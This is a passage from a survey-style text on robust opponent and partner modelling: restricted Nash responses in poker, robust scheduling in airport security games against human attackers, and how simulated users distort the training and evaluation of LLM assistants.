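The break-even rule from the table-setting example shows how sure an agent must be of its opponent's identity to prefer the best response. Suppose the opponent is either A60 or one of seven other programs, and those seven are equally likely. Compared with the equilibrium player, the best response to A60 gains 2,077 if the opponent is A60 and loses about 523 on average if it isn't, so it is worth using if the chance of A60 is above 20%. For PsOpti4, the gain is 101 and the average loss is about 225, so the agent would need to be 69% sure. An unreliable guess about the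 opponent is therefore more useful when the suspected opponent is very weak.

S1239 and S1399 show what happens when the model is nearly right. The same method produced both programs from the same simplified game, and they differ only in how long the computation ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. Johanson and colleagues cite this 30% drop as a sign that best responses are not robust to even slight changes in the model. The equilibrium player, which is the safe default, won 70 from S1239, so the small error reduced the benefit of having a model over playing safe from 36 to 5. With the roles reversed, the benefit fell from 50 to 23.

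Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that a slightly wrong model should do only slight harm, because an agent's expected payoff changes continuously with the opponent's strategy. Like the earlier limit on losses in a one-shot choice, this is correct, but the tolerance can be tiny. If payoffs go up to 10 and the opponent has 1,000 strategies, their bound guarantees a change below 0.1 only when every probability is right to within 0.00001. Poker has vastly more than 1,000 strategies, because a complete strategy specifies what to do in every situation. Even two programs built with the same method can differ by more than this tolerance.

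### Restricted Nash responses

An agent that is unsure of its model might spread its belief over several possible opponents. Ganzfried and Sun prove that this alone does not make the agent more cautious. A strategy's expected payoff against a distribution of opponents equals its payoff against the average opponent, so the agent still plays a best response to one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that thinks its opponent is equally likely to favor rock or to play all three moves equally often would still play paper every time.

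Johanson and colleagues hedge in a different way, with a restricted Nash response:

1. The designer takes a model of the opponent and chooses a probability *p*.
2. A hidden coin toss before each hand decides whom the agent faces. With probability *p*, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise, the opponent knows the agent's strategy and can play in any way.
3. The designer computes an equilibrium of this modified game, in which the agent never learns the result of the toss. The agent's half of the equilibrium is the response.

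If *p* is 0, the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it plays the best response to the model. The choice of *p* resembles the choice of how many models to guard against in robust control. A free opponent holds the agent to the value of the game minus the exploitability of its strategy. Leaving out the value, which is constant, the agent maximizes

$$p\,U(\pi,m)-(1-p)\,\mathrm{ex}(\pi)$$

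where *U*(π, *m*) is what strategy π earns from the modeled opponent and ex(π) is its exploitability. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the agent accepts up to 9 points of exploitability for each extra point it expects to win from the modeled opponent.

Johanson and colleagues also prove that no strategy earns more from the modeled opponent than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. This follows from the formula, because a strategy that earned more and was no more exploitable would score higher in it. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling had proposed such "safe best responses" in 2004, but could compute them only for rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues computed each response in the simplified poker game in less than a day.

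With the rock-lover as the model, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy when *p* is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This earns 0.167 a round from the rock-lover and has an exploitability of 0.33, so the agent wins two-thirds as much as the best response and is one-third as exploitable. Above 8/9, the agent always plays paper.

A simpler hedge is to toss a coin before each round to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. This has the same exploitability, 0.33, but earns only 0.083. The restricted response earns twice as much because it adds rock, which beats the scissors an opponent could use against paper, and never plays scissors, which would lose to the opponent who favors rock.

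Johanson and colleagues found a similar curve in poker when they varied *p* against models of PsOpti4 and A80. The best responses could lose thousands a hand to the opponent best able to exploit them, but giving up a small part of the winnings removed most of that exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off exactly in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. Against one opponent that called too often, a response with *p* = 0.5 and an exact model achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The most exploitable strategy they plotted was the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium. Against such an opponent, many of the agent's actions are almost equally good, and a best response always takes whichever is slightly better, however predictable this makes it.

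For the full poker game, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* separately for each of the seven programs so that the exploitability was about 100 in the simplified game. The table compares the results with those of the best responses and the equilibrium player.

| Program | Winnings of the restricted response to it | Restricted response, average with the other seven | Best response, average with the other seven | Equilibrium player, average with the other seven |
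|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 | −167 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | 32 | −63 | 46 |
| A60 | 582 | 7 | −472 | 51 |
| A80 | 293 | 11 | −318 | 58 |
| S1239 | 111 | 52 | −11 | 54 |
| S1399 | 112 | 50 | −30 | 54 |
| S2298 | 31 | 57 | −2 | 62 |

Against the weakest programs, the restricted response wins much less than the best response. It won 582 from A60, about a quarter of what the best response won. Against opponents they weren't designed for, the restricted responses all averaged less than the equilibrium player, but by no more than 48. The restricted response is therefore worth using even if an agent is only about 8% sure that it faces A60, or 31% sure that it faces PsOpti4.

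A restricted response also kept most of its benefit when the model was slightly wrong. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239 itself. The error reduced the benefit over playing the equilibrium strategy from 41 to 35, while for best responses the same error had reduced it from 36 to 5.

In another test, an agent had responses to four of the programs and learned during a match which response to use. It played two independently developed programs that it had no model of. When it used restricted responses, it won more against them than the equilibrium player did, but when it used best responses, it did poorly against both.

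Ganzfried and Sun call restricted Nash responses excessively conservative, because these responses guard against an opponent who punishes the agent as much as possible. They would rather guard against opponents who play almost as the model predicts, which might well allow more exploitation when a designer has good data. But guarding against a punishing opponent made the responses much better against programs they weren't designed for, even though none of the programs in the poker table was trying to punish them.

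### Models fitted to too few hands

Millions of observed hands are rarely available. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses can fail when the model comes from less data. Their opponent was a slightly too aggressive program that no strategy in the simplified game could beat by more than 28. They collected a million games between this program and a player that called or raised at random and never folded.

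As they raised *p*, the responses kept winning more from the model but eventually won less from the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. Data from the program playing against itself were useless, because a program playing itself never reaches many of the situations that a counter-strategy would put it in. In those situations, the model defaulted to predicting that the program would call. The network trained without examples of a driver yielding had failed for a similar reason.

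A single *p* for the whole game treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling's alternative, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability at each decision point *I*. One version uses

$$p(I)=P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{n_I+s}$$

where *n* is the number of times they saw the opponent act at that point, *s* is a constant, and *P*max limits the agent's confidence. With *s* = 1 and *P*max = 1, the agent trusts the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. At a point with no observations, it prepares for the worst.

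Johanson and Bowling show that this rule, with *P*max = 1, protects the agent against a range of prior beliefs. It is equivalent to letting an adversary add *s* imaginary observations at every decision point before the agent estimates the opponent's habits. These observations can distort the estimate badly where real data are scarce, but hardly at all where they are plentiful.

The formula and two similar rules avoided the fall in winnings, even with *P*max = 1. A cruder rule that used the data at every point with at least one observation did not prevent the fall, so part of the problem came from points with very few observations. With a rule that raised confidence steadily up to ten observations, 100 or 1,000 games added very little to the winnings, but they also added very little exploitability when *P*max was below 1. Data from the program playing itself also became useful, although games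 against the random opponent were still better.

### Raising *p* as the evidence comes in

Li and Huang's agent starts with equilibrium play and raises *p* during a match. It groups similar decision points and tracks how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies at least 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. Before playing a new response, it computes the response's exploitability in the original game and discards any response that exceeds a budget. An error in the model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its exploitability above the budget.

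They tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents, in matches of 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Near the end of the matches, it won 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play would have. A more cautious agent, which kept to equilibrium play until its winnings from occasional tests confirmed a weakness, gained only 0.034. The best response to each opponent's true strategy would have gained 1.169, so the first agent achieved only about 18% of the possible gain.

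Choosing *p* during the match added little in this test. An agent that used the same model but kept *p* at 0.5 gained 0.193, and its exploitability never exceeded 0.143. But its design did not guarantee low exploitability, and in another test a fixed *p* of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the best response and equilibrium play gained 0.227, slightly more than the new method, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

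The budget matters most when an opponent is deceptive. In one test, the opponent pretended to have a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it. The agent with a budget lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without one lost 1.25.

Small habits spread over many situations take a long time to confirm. The agent faced 12 opponents with such habits. It began exploiting one of them in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. The method also requires a game small enough for the agent to compute exploitability exactly. Milec and colleagues extend restricted Nash responses to larger games by searching only a few moves ahead. But with a limited set of strategies for the rest of the game, their agent could not find an unexploitable strategy even in Leduc.

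In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) instead trained a neural network against a varied pool of weak poker players. It learned to use earlier hands to exploit opponents, including ones unlike those in the pool, and did no worse against equilibrium players. This result is weaker than a limit on how much any opponent could exploit the network. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays paper also breaks even against an equilibrium player, but loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

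### Guards, gates and human attackers

The opponents in all these poker experiments were programs. Researchers have studied the same trade-off with people in security games, in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it and picks a target. A game in which one side commits first is called a Stackelberg game. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) report in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that Los Angeles International Airport had used software based on such games since August 2007.

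A defender may not know whether the attacker has studied the guards' schedule. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under one restriction on the schedules, the defender can make the same choice either way, because any schedule that is optimal to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Security games are usually not zero-sum, because the two sides may value the targets differently. The attacker's mistakes can therefore hurt the defender. Pita, Jain and colleagues introduce the idea of committing first with a small game that also illustrates this danger. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

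| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing *a* two-thirds of the time. The follower then earns 2/3 on average from either reply. The usual solution assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor and plays *d*, which gives the leader 3.67. If the follower plays *c*, the leader gets only 1.67, less than the 2 it could guarantee by always playing *a*. Assuming an optimal opponent is cautious in a zero-sum game, but it can be risky here because the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie.

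Pita, Jain and colleagues tested six ways of setting the schedule on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in settings based on the airport. The method that assumed a perfectly rational attacker sometimes did worse than simple baselines, such as guarding targets at random and maximizing the worst-case payoff. The best method allowed for people's imprecise choices and biased judgments of probability.

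*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) compared two less demanding assumptions about the attacker. One is the quantal response model, another name for the Boltzmann-rational model, with λ in place of β. The paper set λ at about 0.75, so the attacker is about twice as likely to choose a target worth one point more than another. The defender plays a best response to this noisy attacker.

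The other method, MATCH, doesn't predict how often attackers will make mistakes. It expects the attacker to choose the best target, but it limits how much any other choice can hurt the defender. If *t* is the attacker's best target and *t*′ any other, the defender's schedule must satisfy

$$U_D(t)-U_D(t')\le k\,\big[U_A(t)-U_A(t')\big]$$

where the subscripts *D* and *A* stand for defender and attacker. (The full method can also plan on a payoff below the one at *t*.) With *k* = 1, an attacker's mistake can't cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. Large values of *k* give the usual solution, and *k* = 0 gives the best worst-case guarantee. In the small game above, a leader using this rule with *k* = 1 would always play *b*. The leader then expects 3 instead of 3.67. A mistake by the follower would still cost the leader 2, but it would now cost the follower 2 as well.

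Pita and colleagues recruited 363 people online to play 8,823 games in which three guards protected eight gates. Players saw the chance that a guard would be at each gate and the rewards and penalties for both sides, and they earned bonuses for successful attacks. The researchers kept *k* at 1 throughout. Across 100 newly generated payoff settings, MATCH did significantly better for the defender in 42, the quantal response method did significantly better in 6, and there was no significant difference in the other 52.

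The quantal response model described these attackers poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 settings. A defender who trusts the model leaves few guards at the gates where it predicts few attacks, and loses heavily if people attack those gates anyway. In the 17 settings where the test did not reject the model, the quantal response method won three times, MATCH won twice, and neither won in the other 12.

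The researchers then fitted λ separately in 15 settings and had 41 people play both methods again. MATCH was still significantly better in eight settings, and the quantal response method was significantly better in none. But all 15 came from the 42 settings that MATCH had already won, so this retest favored MATCH. The fitted values of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and the test still rejected the model in all 15 settings, which means that the model's form was wrong as well as its parameter.

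### A better model of the attacker

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice but changed what attackers are trying to maximize. In a standard quantal response model, attackers combine the chance of capture with the reward and penalty to get an expected value. In the new model, they simply add up the three factors with different weights. The probability of attacking gate *t* is

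$$q_t\propto e^{-9.85\,x_t+0.37\,R_t+0.15\,P_t}$$

where *x* is the chance that a guard is there, *R* is the reward for success and *P*, a negative number, is the penalty for getting caught. An extra 10 percentage points of protection deters attackers as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points, however much is at stake.

They fitted the weights to ten games that 33 people had played. In 100 other settings, the new model's predictions passed a statistical test in 51% of cases, and the standard model's passed in 8%. They then tested a defender that best-responds to the new model on 547 people in 11,102 games. The table compares their main results with those from 2012 and shows the number of payoff settings in which each method was significantly better.

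| Model that the defender responds to | Attackers | Model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, one λ | Online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Quantal response, λ refitted | Online workers | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Weighted factors | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Weighted factors | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Weighted factors, 24 gates | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
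| Weighted factors refitted, 24 gates | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The fitted model now beat the cautious method that had beaten the earlier one, but its advantage shrank when the attackers or the task changed. In the test with expert attackers, 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit played against a defender that used weights fitted to online workers. The first test of the larger game, with 24 gates and 9 guards, used weights from the eight-gate game. Refitting the weights to 388 choices in the larger game increased the model's wins from 8 to 11 and reduced its losses from 3 to 1. In these tests, a moderately wrong model therefore lost part of its advantage but did not become worse than the cautious method overall.

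Assuming a perfectly rational attacker worked badly even against experts. In all 22 settings, the defender that used the weighted model got a higher average payoff than one that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was significant in 19. The experts chose better than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were still far from perfect.

Nguyen and colleagues also improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's losses with the weighted factors and using the model to choose *k*. Compared with this version, the defense that relied fully on the model did significantly better in five settings and significantly worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 14. A good model can therefore improve a cautious method too, and much of the earlier gap may have come from how crudely MATCH represented the attacker.

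These tests treat attackers' habits as fixed. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied repeated attacks in *A Game of Thrones* and argued that existing fitted models leave out how attackers adapt to their own past successes and failures. A defender who plays the best response to last month's attacks may therefore be preparing for an approach the attackers have already changed.

### Why a teammate offers no such guarantee

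The guarantee of equilibrium play holds only when the opponent's interests directly oppose the agent's. In the common-payoff game tree, a teammate's unexpected reply can't improve on the best joint plan and may ruin it.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines a strategy's vulnerability as its payoff with the players it trained with minus its payoff with the worst new ones. In the paper's simplest example, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One agent learns in self-play to choose *a*, and another learns *b*. When they are paired, both get 0 even though each plays an equilibrium strategy, so each strategy has a vulnerability of 1. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side earns the value of the game against any equilibrium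 strategy for the other.

With three players, an equilibrium strategy may not be safe even if the total payoff is fixed. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, two players can attack each other or a third, who can defend or relax. It is an equilibrium for the first two to attack each other while the third relaxes, since the third then loses nothing by relaxing. But if both attack the third player instead, that player loses twice as much as it would from one attack. Self-play has nevertheless produced programs that beat professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright's experiments suggest that, in the situations self-play reaches, such games behave almost like a set of separate two-player games.

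A designer could still compute a cooperative agent's score with the worst possible partner, but that score may not help much in deciding which agent is better. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each cook needs the other, every strategy scores zero with a partner who refuses to move, so all strategies have the same worst-case score. To hedge in a cooperative game, the designer therefore has to choose which partners to plan for.

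Success in team games can also hide poor coordination, because an agent that is good enough on its own can win with a teammate it doesn't understand. Carroll and colleagues note that teams of people and AI agents did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain this.

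## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

People who use a chatbot want it to succeed, so a conversation is more cooperative than competitive, and the developer has to choose which users the assistant should prepare for. Reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than real people can easily supply, so a second language model, called a user simulator, often plays the user and serves as the assistant's partner model.

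*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes training that resembles an assistance game. The simulator receives a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, while the assistant receives only the messages. The simulator's replies determine how the conversation continues, so it is part of the assistant's environment, as the cloned cooks were in Overcooked. At the end, other language models that are given the goal grade the conversation. The assistant is trained to get higher grades, which makes it an approximate best response to the simulator.

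Developers also test finished assistants with simulators. An error in the partner model then leaves the assistant unchanged but distorts its score.

Most developers build a simulator by instructing an existing chat model to play a user. They can also fine-tune a model on messages that people wrote to chatbots. This is behavior cloning applied to text, and it produces a fitted model.

### How simulated users differ from people

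*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks describes what an airline passenger or online shopper wants. The agent can look up and change records but must follow company policy, and a program checks whether the final records are correct. Three people played the customer in each task, and the agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

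In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and a ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight, partly because the agent at first failed to find the account.

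Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. People more often accused the agent of something, while simulators more often suggested another approach. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models were not much better at imitating users. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 was barely more human-like as a user than Qwen3-8B, a much less capable model.

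Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MIMESIS* that simulated users differ from real ones because developers train chat models to be helpful and explicit, and the models keep these habits when they play the user. Google Research's *ConvApparel* adds that simulated users can be unusually patient and have encyclopedic knowledge of the subject. Real users also keep many of their opinions to themselves. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that a dissatisfied user may rephrase the request instead of complaining. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 replies from real users, and it found criticism of the assistant in 14% and praise in 1%.

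Instructing a simulator to act more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

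### Scores that mislead

The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and lower with the four simulators fine-tuned to act like people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those four simulators' trouble following the task instructions.

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap with newer models. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with users simulated by three frontier models, and they give its success rate with people as 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues measured the same rate with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap may come from the newer agent rather than the simulators.

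A simulator can also be wrong in both directions at once. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. On the hardest tasks the simulated conversations never succeeded, and on the easiest they always did. About 40 people in each of nine groups, defined by country, dialect and age, then did four tasks each with the same agent. (One group had only 22.)

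With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% average with simulated users. But at a typical level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulator. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

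Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group probably landed there by chance. Chance doesn't explain the gap at 60% in the same way. The simulated average over all the shopping tasks was 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should do slightly better on a second try, not much worse.

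The simulator's average score was accurate for some people and not for others. White participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. A developer who relied on the simulated score would not see the gap between these groups.

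Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. An agent for real customers may therefore need to get better at noticing confusion, but developers who saw only the simulated failures might conclude that it mainly needs to carry out requests more accurately.

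Some simulators also rate the agent, which adds another source of error. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale. The program that checks the records was also a poor substitute for people's opinions, since people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. So even a perfect model of customers' behavior would not have made the benchmark a good measure of what they want.

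Neither study shows that simulators lead developers to choose the wrong agent, because people in each study talked with only one agent. If a simulator added ten points to every agent's score, the ranking would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Testing the trained assistants with people

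Suh and colleagues tested whether a better simulator produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. The simplest simulator was Qwen2.5-14B with instructions to play a user. A second version started from a real user's opening message, and a third received a random personality, such as an impatient one. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the same 14B model on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

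The table shows the average grade out of 100 that each assistant received with the first and fourth simulators, then how often it beat the untrained assistant. In WildBench, the assistant writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and other language models judge the reply against a checklist. In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

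| Simulator used in training | Grade with simple role-player | Grade with fine-tuned simulator | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player, random personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

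The assistant trained with the simple role-player gained 20 points with that simulator and 12 with the fine-tuned one, but people did not clearly prefer it to the untrained assistant. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate, 46.5% to 54.9%, is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

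When tested with the role-player, the assistant trained on the role-player got practically the same grade as the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. Even if every user had behaved like the role-player, a developer would have lost almost nothing by training on the fine-tuned simulator instead.

Using a more capable model to role-play users did not help much. When Suh and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the version with random personalities, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. With fine-tuned simulators, size did help: the win rate was 67.9% with a 7B model and 75.0% with a 32B one. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, probably because a correct answer there depends less on how the user behaves.

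The fine-tuned simulator may have helped because it was realistic or because it was varied, and the Overcooked experiments left the same uncertainty. Random personalities added variety without fitting the simulator to data, and training with them produced nearly half of the fine-tuned simulator's improvement over the simple role-player on WildBench. Nobody tested the resulting assistant with people, so the gap between it and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator is uncertain. WildBench also comes from WildChat, which may have favored the simulator that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat, but the test with people did not have this problem.

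A fine-tuned simulator can be useful without accurately copying a person. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had built in a similar way, scored 62.0 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used, below most prompted models. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Customer service requires the simulator to follow a detailed brief, which matters less in open conversation. However, Naous and colleagues report that fine-tuned simulators trained better assistants than prompted ones did.

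### Users whose messages arrive incomplete

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies only how much of the user's message reaches the agent, whereas replacing a role-player with a fine-tuned simulator changes many things at once. The experiments used a cooperative simulator and no real people. The simulator wrote complete replies, and the researchers then replaced each sentence with an "inaudible" marker with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulator received no information about which sentences the agent had missed.

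Bao and colleagues trained some agents with complete replies and others with incomplete ones, then tested each agent with both. They used shopping tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and travel and restaurant bookings from ToolWOZ. The table shows the success rates for agents based on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Replies in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
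|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with complete replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench when sentences went missing. The agent trained with missing sentences did no better in that condition, so almost all of the loss came from the missing information rather than from a wrong partner model. Having the wrong model had almost no effect on scores in either task. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since three training runs with the same settings on ToolWOZ differed by as much as 6.1 points.

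Training with the ideal user still helped with users who were not ideal. It raised success when users gave incomplete replies by 9.2 points on τ²-bench and 5.6 on ToolWOZ.

The agents may have failed to benefit from the right partner model because they couldn't work out how to respond to it, as happened with the first assistants in the building game. When the instructions warned that replies might be incomplete, agents asked questions about five times as often when a sentence was missing, but their success on ToolWOZ changed by less than two points. They often didn't recognize which missing detail mattered.

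The standard training method made this hard to learn. It gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so a question that recovers a missing date gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to find it. Their method, STAGPO, then compares messages from different conversations that reached the same situation and gives more credit to those that led to better results.

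With 40% of sentences missing on ToolWOZ, STAGPO agents trained under the same conditions succeeded 76.8% of the time with a 2B model and 81.5% with a 4B model. Agents trained with complete replies succeeded 72.9% and 80.8% of the time. Training with the right partner model therefore raised the success rate by 3.9 and 0.7 percentage points, though the second difference is too small to be much evidence of a benefit. Real users may be harder to help than these simulated ones, because a person who forgets to mention something leaves no marker in place of the missing sentence.

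### Training on a purpose-built simulator

Phan and colleagues built a simulator, MIMESIS, specifically to train agents. They first trained it to predict what people wrote next in recorded conversations. They then identified 13 habits that make users difficult, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late or not answering a question. These came from 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they rewarded the simulator for showing these habits naturally and at suitable moments.

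One agent trained with the 9B version of MIMESIS as its simulated user, and another trained with GPT-5.5. Both were then tested in eight environments with nine other simulators, but not with people. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent. The comparison did not include an untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much training with either simulator helped.

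A closer match between the training and test users doesn't seem to explain this advantage. Five of the nine test users were general-purpose models, and the other four had been trained to simulate people. The MIMESIS-trained agent's average lead was 3.4 points in both groups. It even led by 4.25 points when GPT-5.6 played the user, although GPT-5.6 is presumably more like GPT-5.5 than like MIMESIS. Practice with difficult users may have taught the agent more. In that case, MIMESIS would be more useful for training, but the result wouldn't show that it models people better.

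MIMESIS did come closer than GPT-5.5 to human results on τ-bench. Across levels of difficulty, success rates with MIMESIS differed from those with people by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. It is again unclear which agent the human figures came from.

### The ideal user as a near-optimal assumption

In practice, using a role-playing simulator is closer to assuming a coordinating expert than to having a detailed model of people, even though the language model behind it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The simulated user knows the goal, states it early, answers questions and adapts to the agent. It also makes the goal easy to infer, as a pedagogic human would. A fine-tuned simulator with a goal is more like a noisy pursuer of that goal, like the hybrid builder in the Minecraft game.

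This helps explain the inflated scores. The agent in the common-payoff tree earned less than it expected for the same reason. But the simulators are not optimal partners. They sometimes hedge more than people do, and people may have completed some tasks on which the simulated customer always failed. An agent's score with a cooperative simulator is therefore not a reliable upper limit on its score with people.

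How much training with an ideal user harms an assistant depends on how real users differ from that ideal. If they leave out information that the agent cannot recover, every agent does worse, and a more realistic training partner makes little difference, as Bao and colleagues found with standard training. If they are vague or change direction over several turns, an assistant can learn to handle this. In simulated conversations, Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind as the conversation went on, because the fine-tuned simulator's later messages were unlike anything it had practiced with. Their test with people is the best evidence that training with role-players harms assistants, but it involved a 3B assistant and three kinds of writing, and the role-player differed from people in more than its cooperativeness.

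Developers can easily miss this problem, because an assistant tested with the simulator it was trained on will appear to have improved whether or not people would notice any difference. The assistant trained with the role-player showed an apparent gain of 20 points when tested with the role-player, and 12 when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. A developer could have inferred from the drop that some of the improvement was specific to the role-player, but not that people would see none of it.

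## Ways to use a human model without depending on it

Developers rarely know in advance how real users will differ from the ones they modeled. They can still benefit from a model if the agent's plan also works with somewhat different people, or if the agent relies on the model less once its predictions become inaccurate. Other methods don't use a fitted model. All of these precautions have a drawback, which is often that the agent gains less than it would have with an accurate model.

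### Planning for a range of partners

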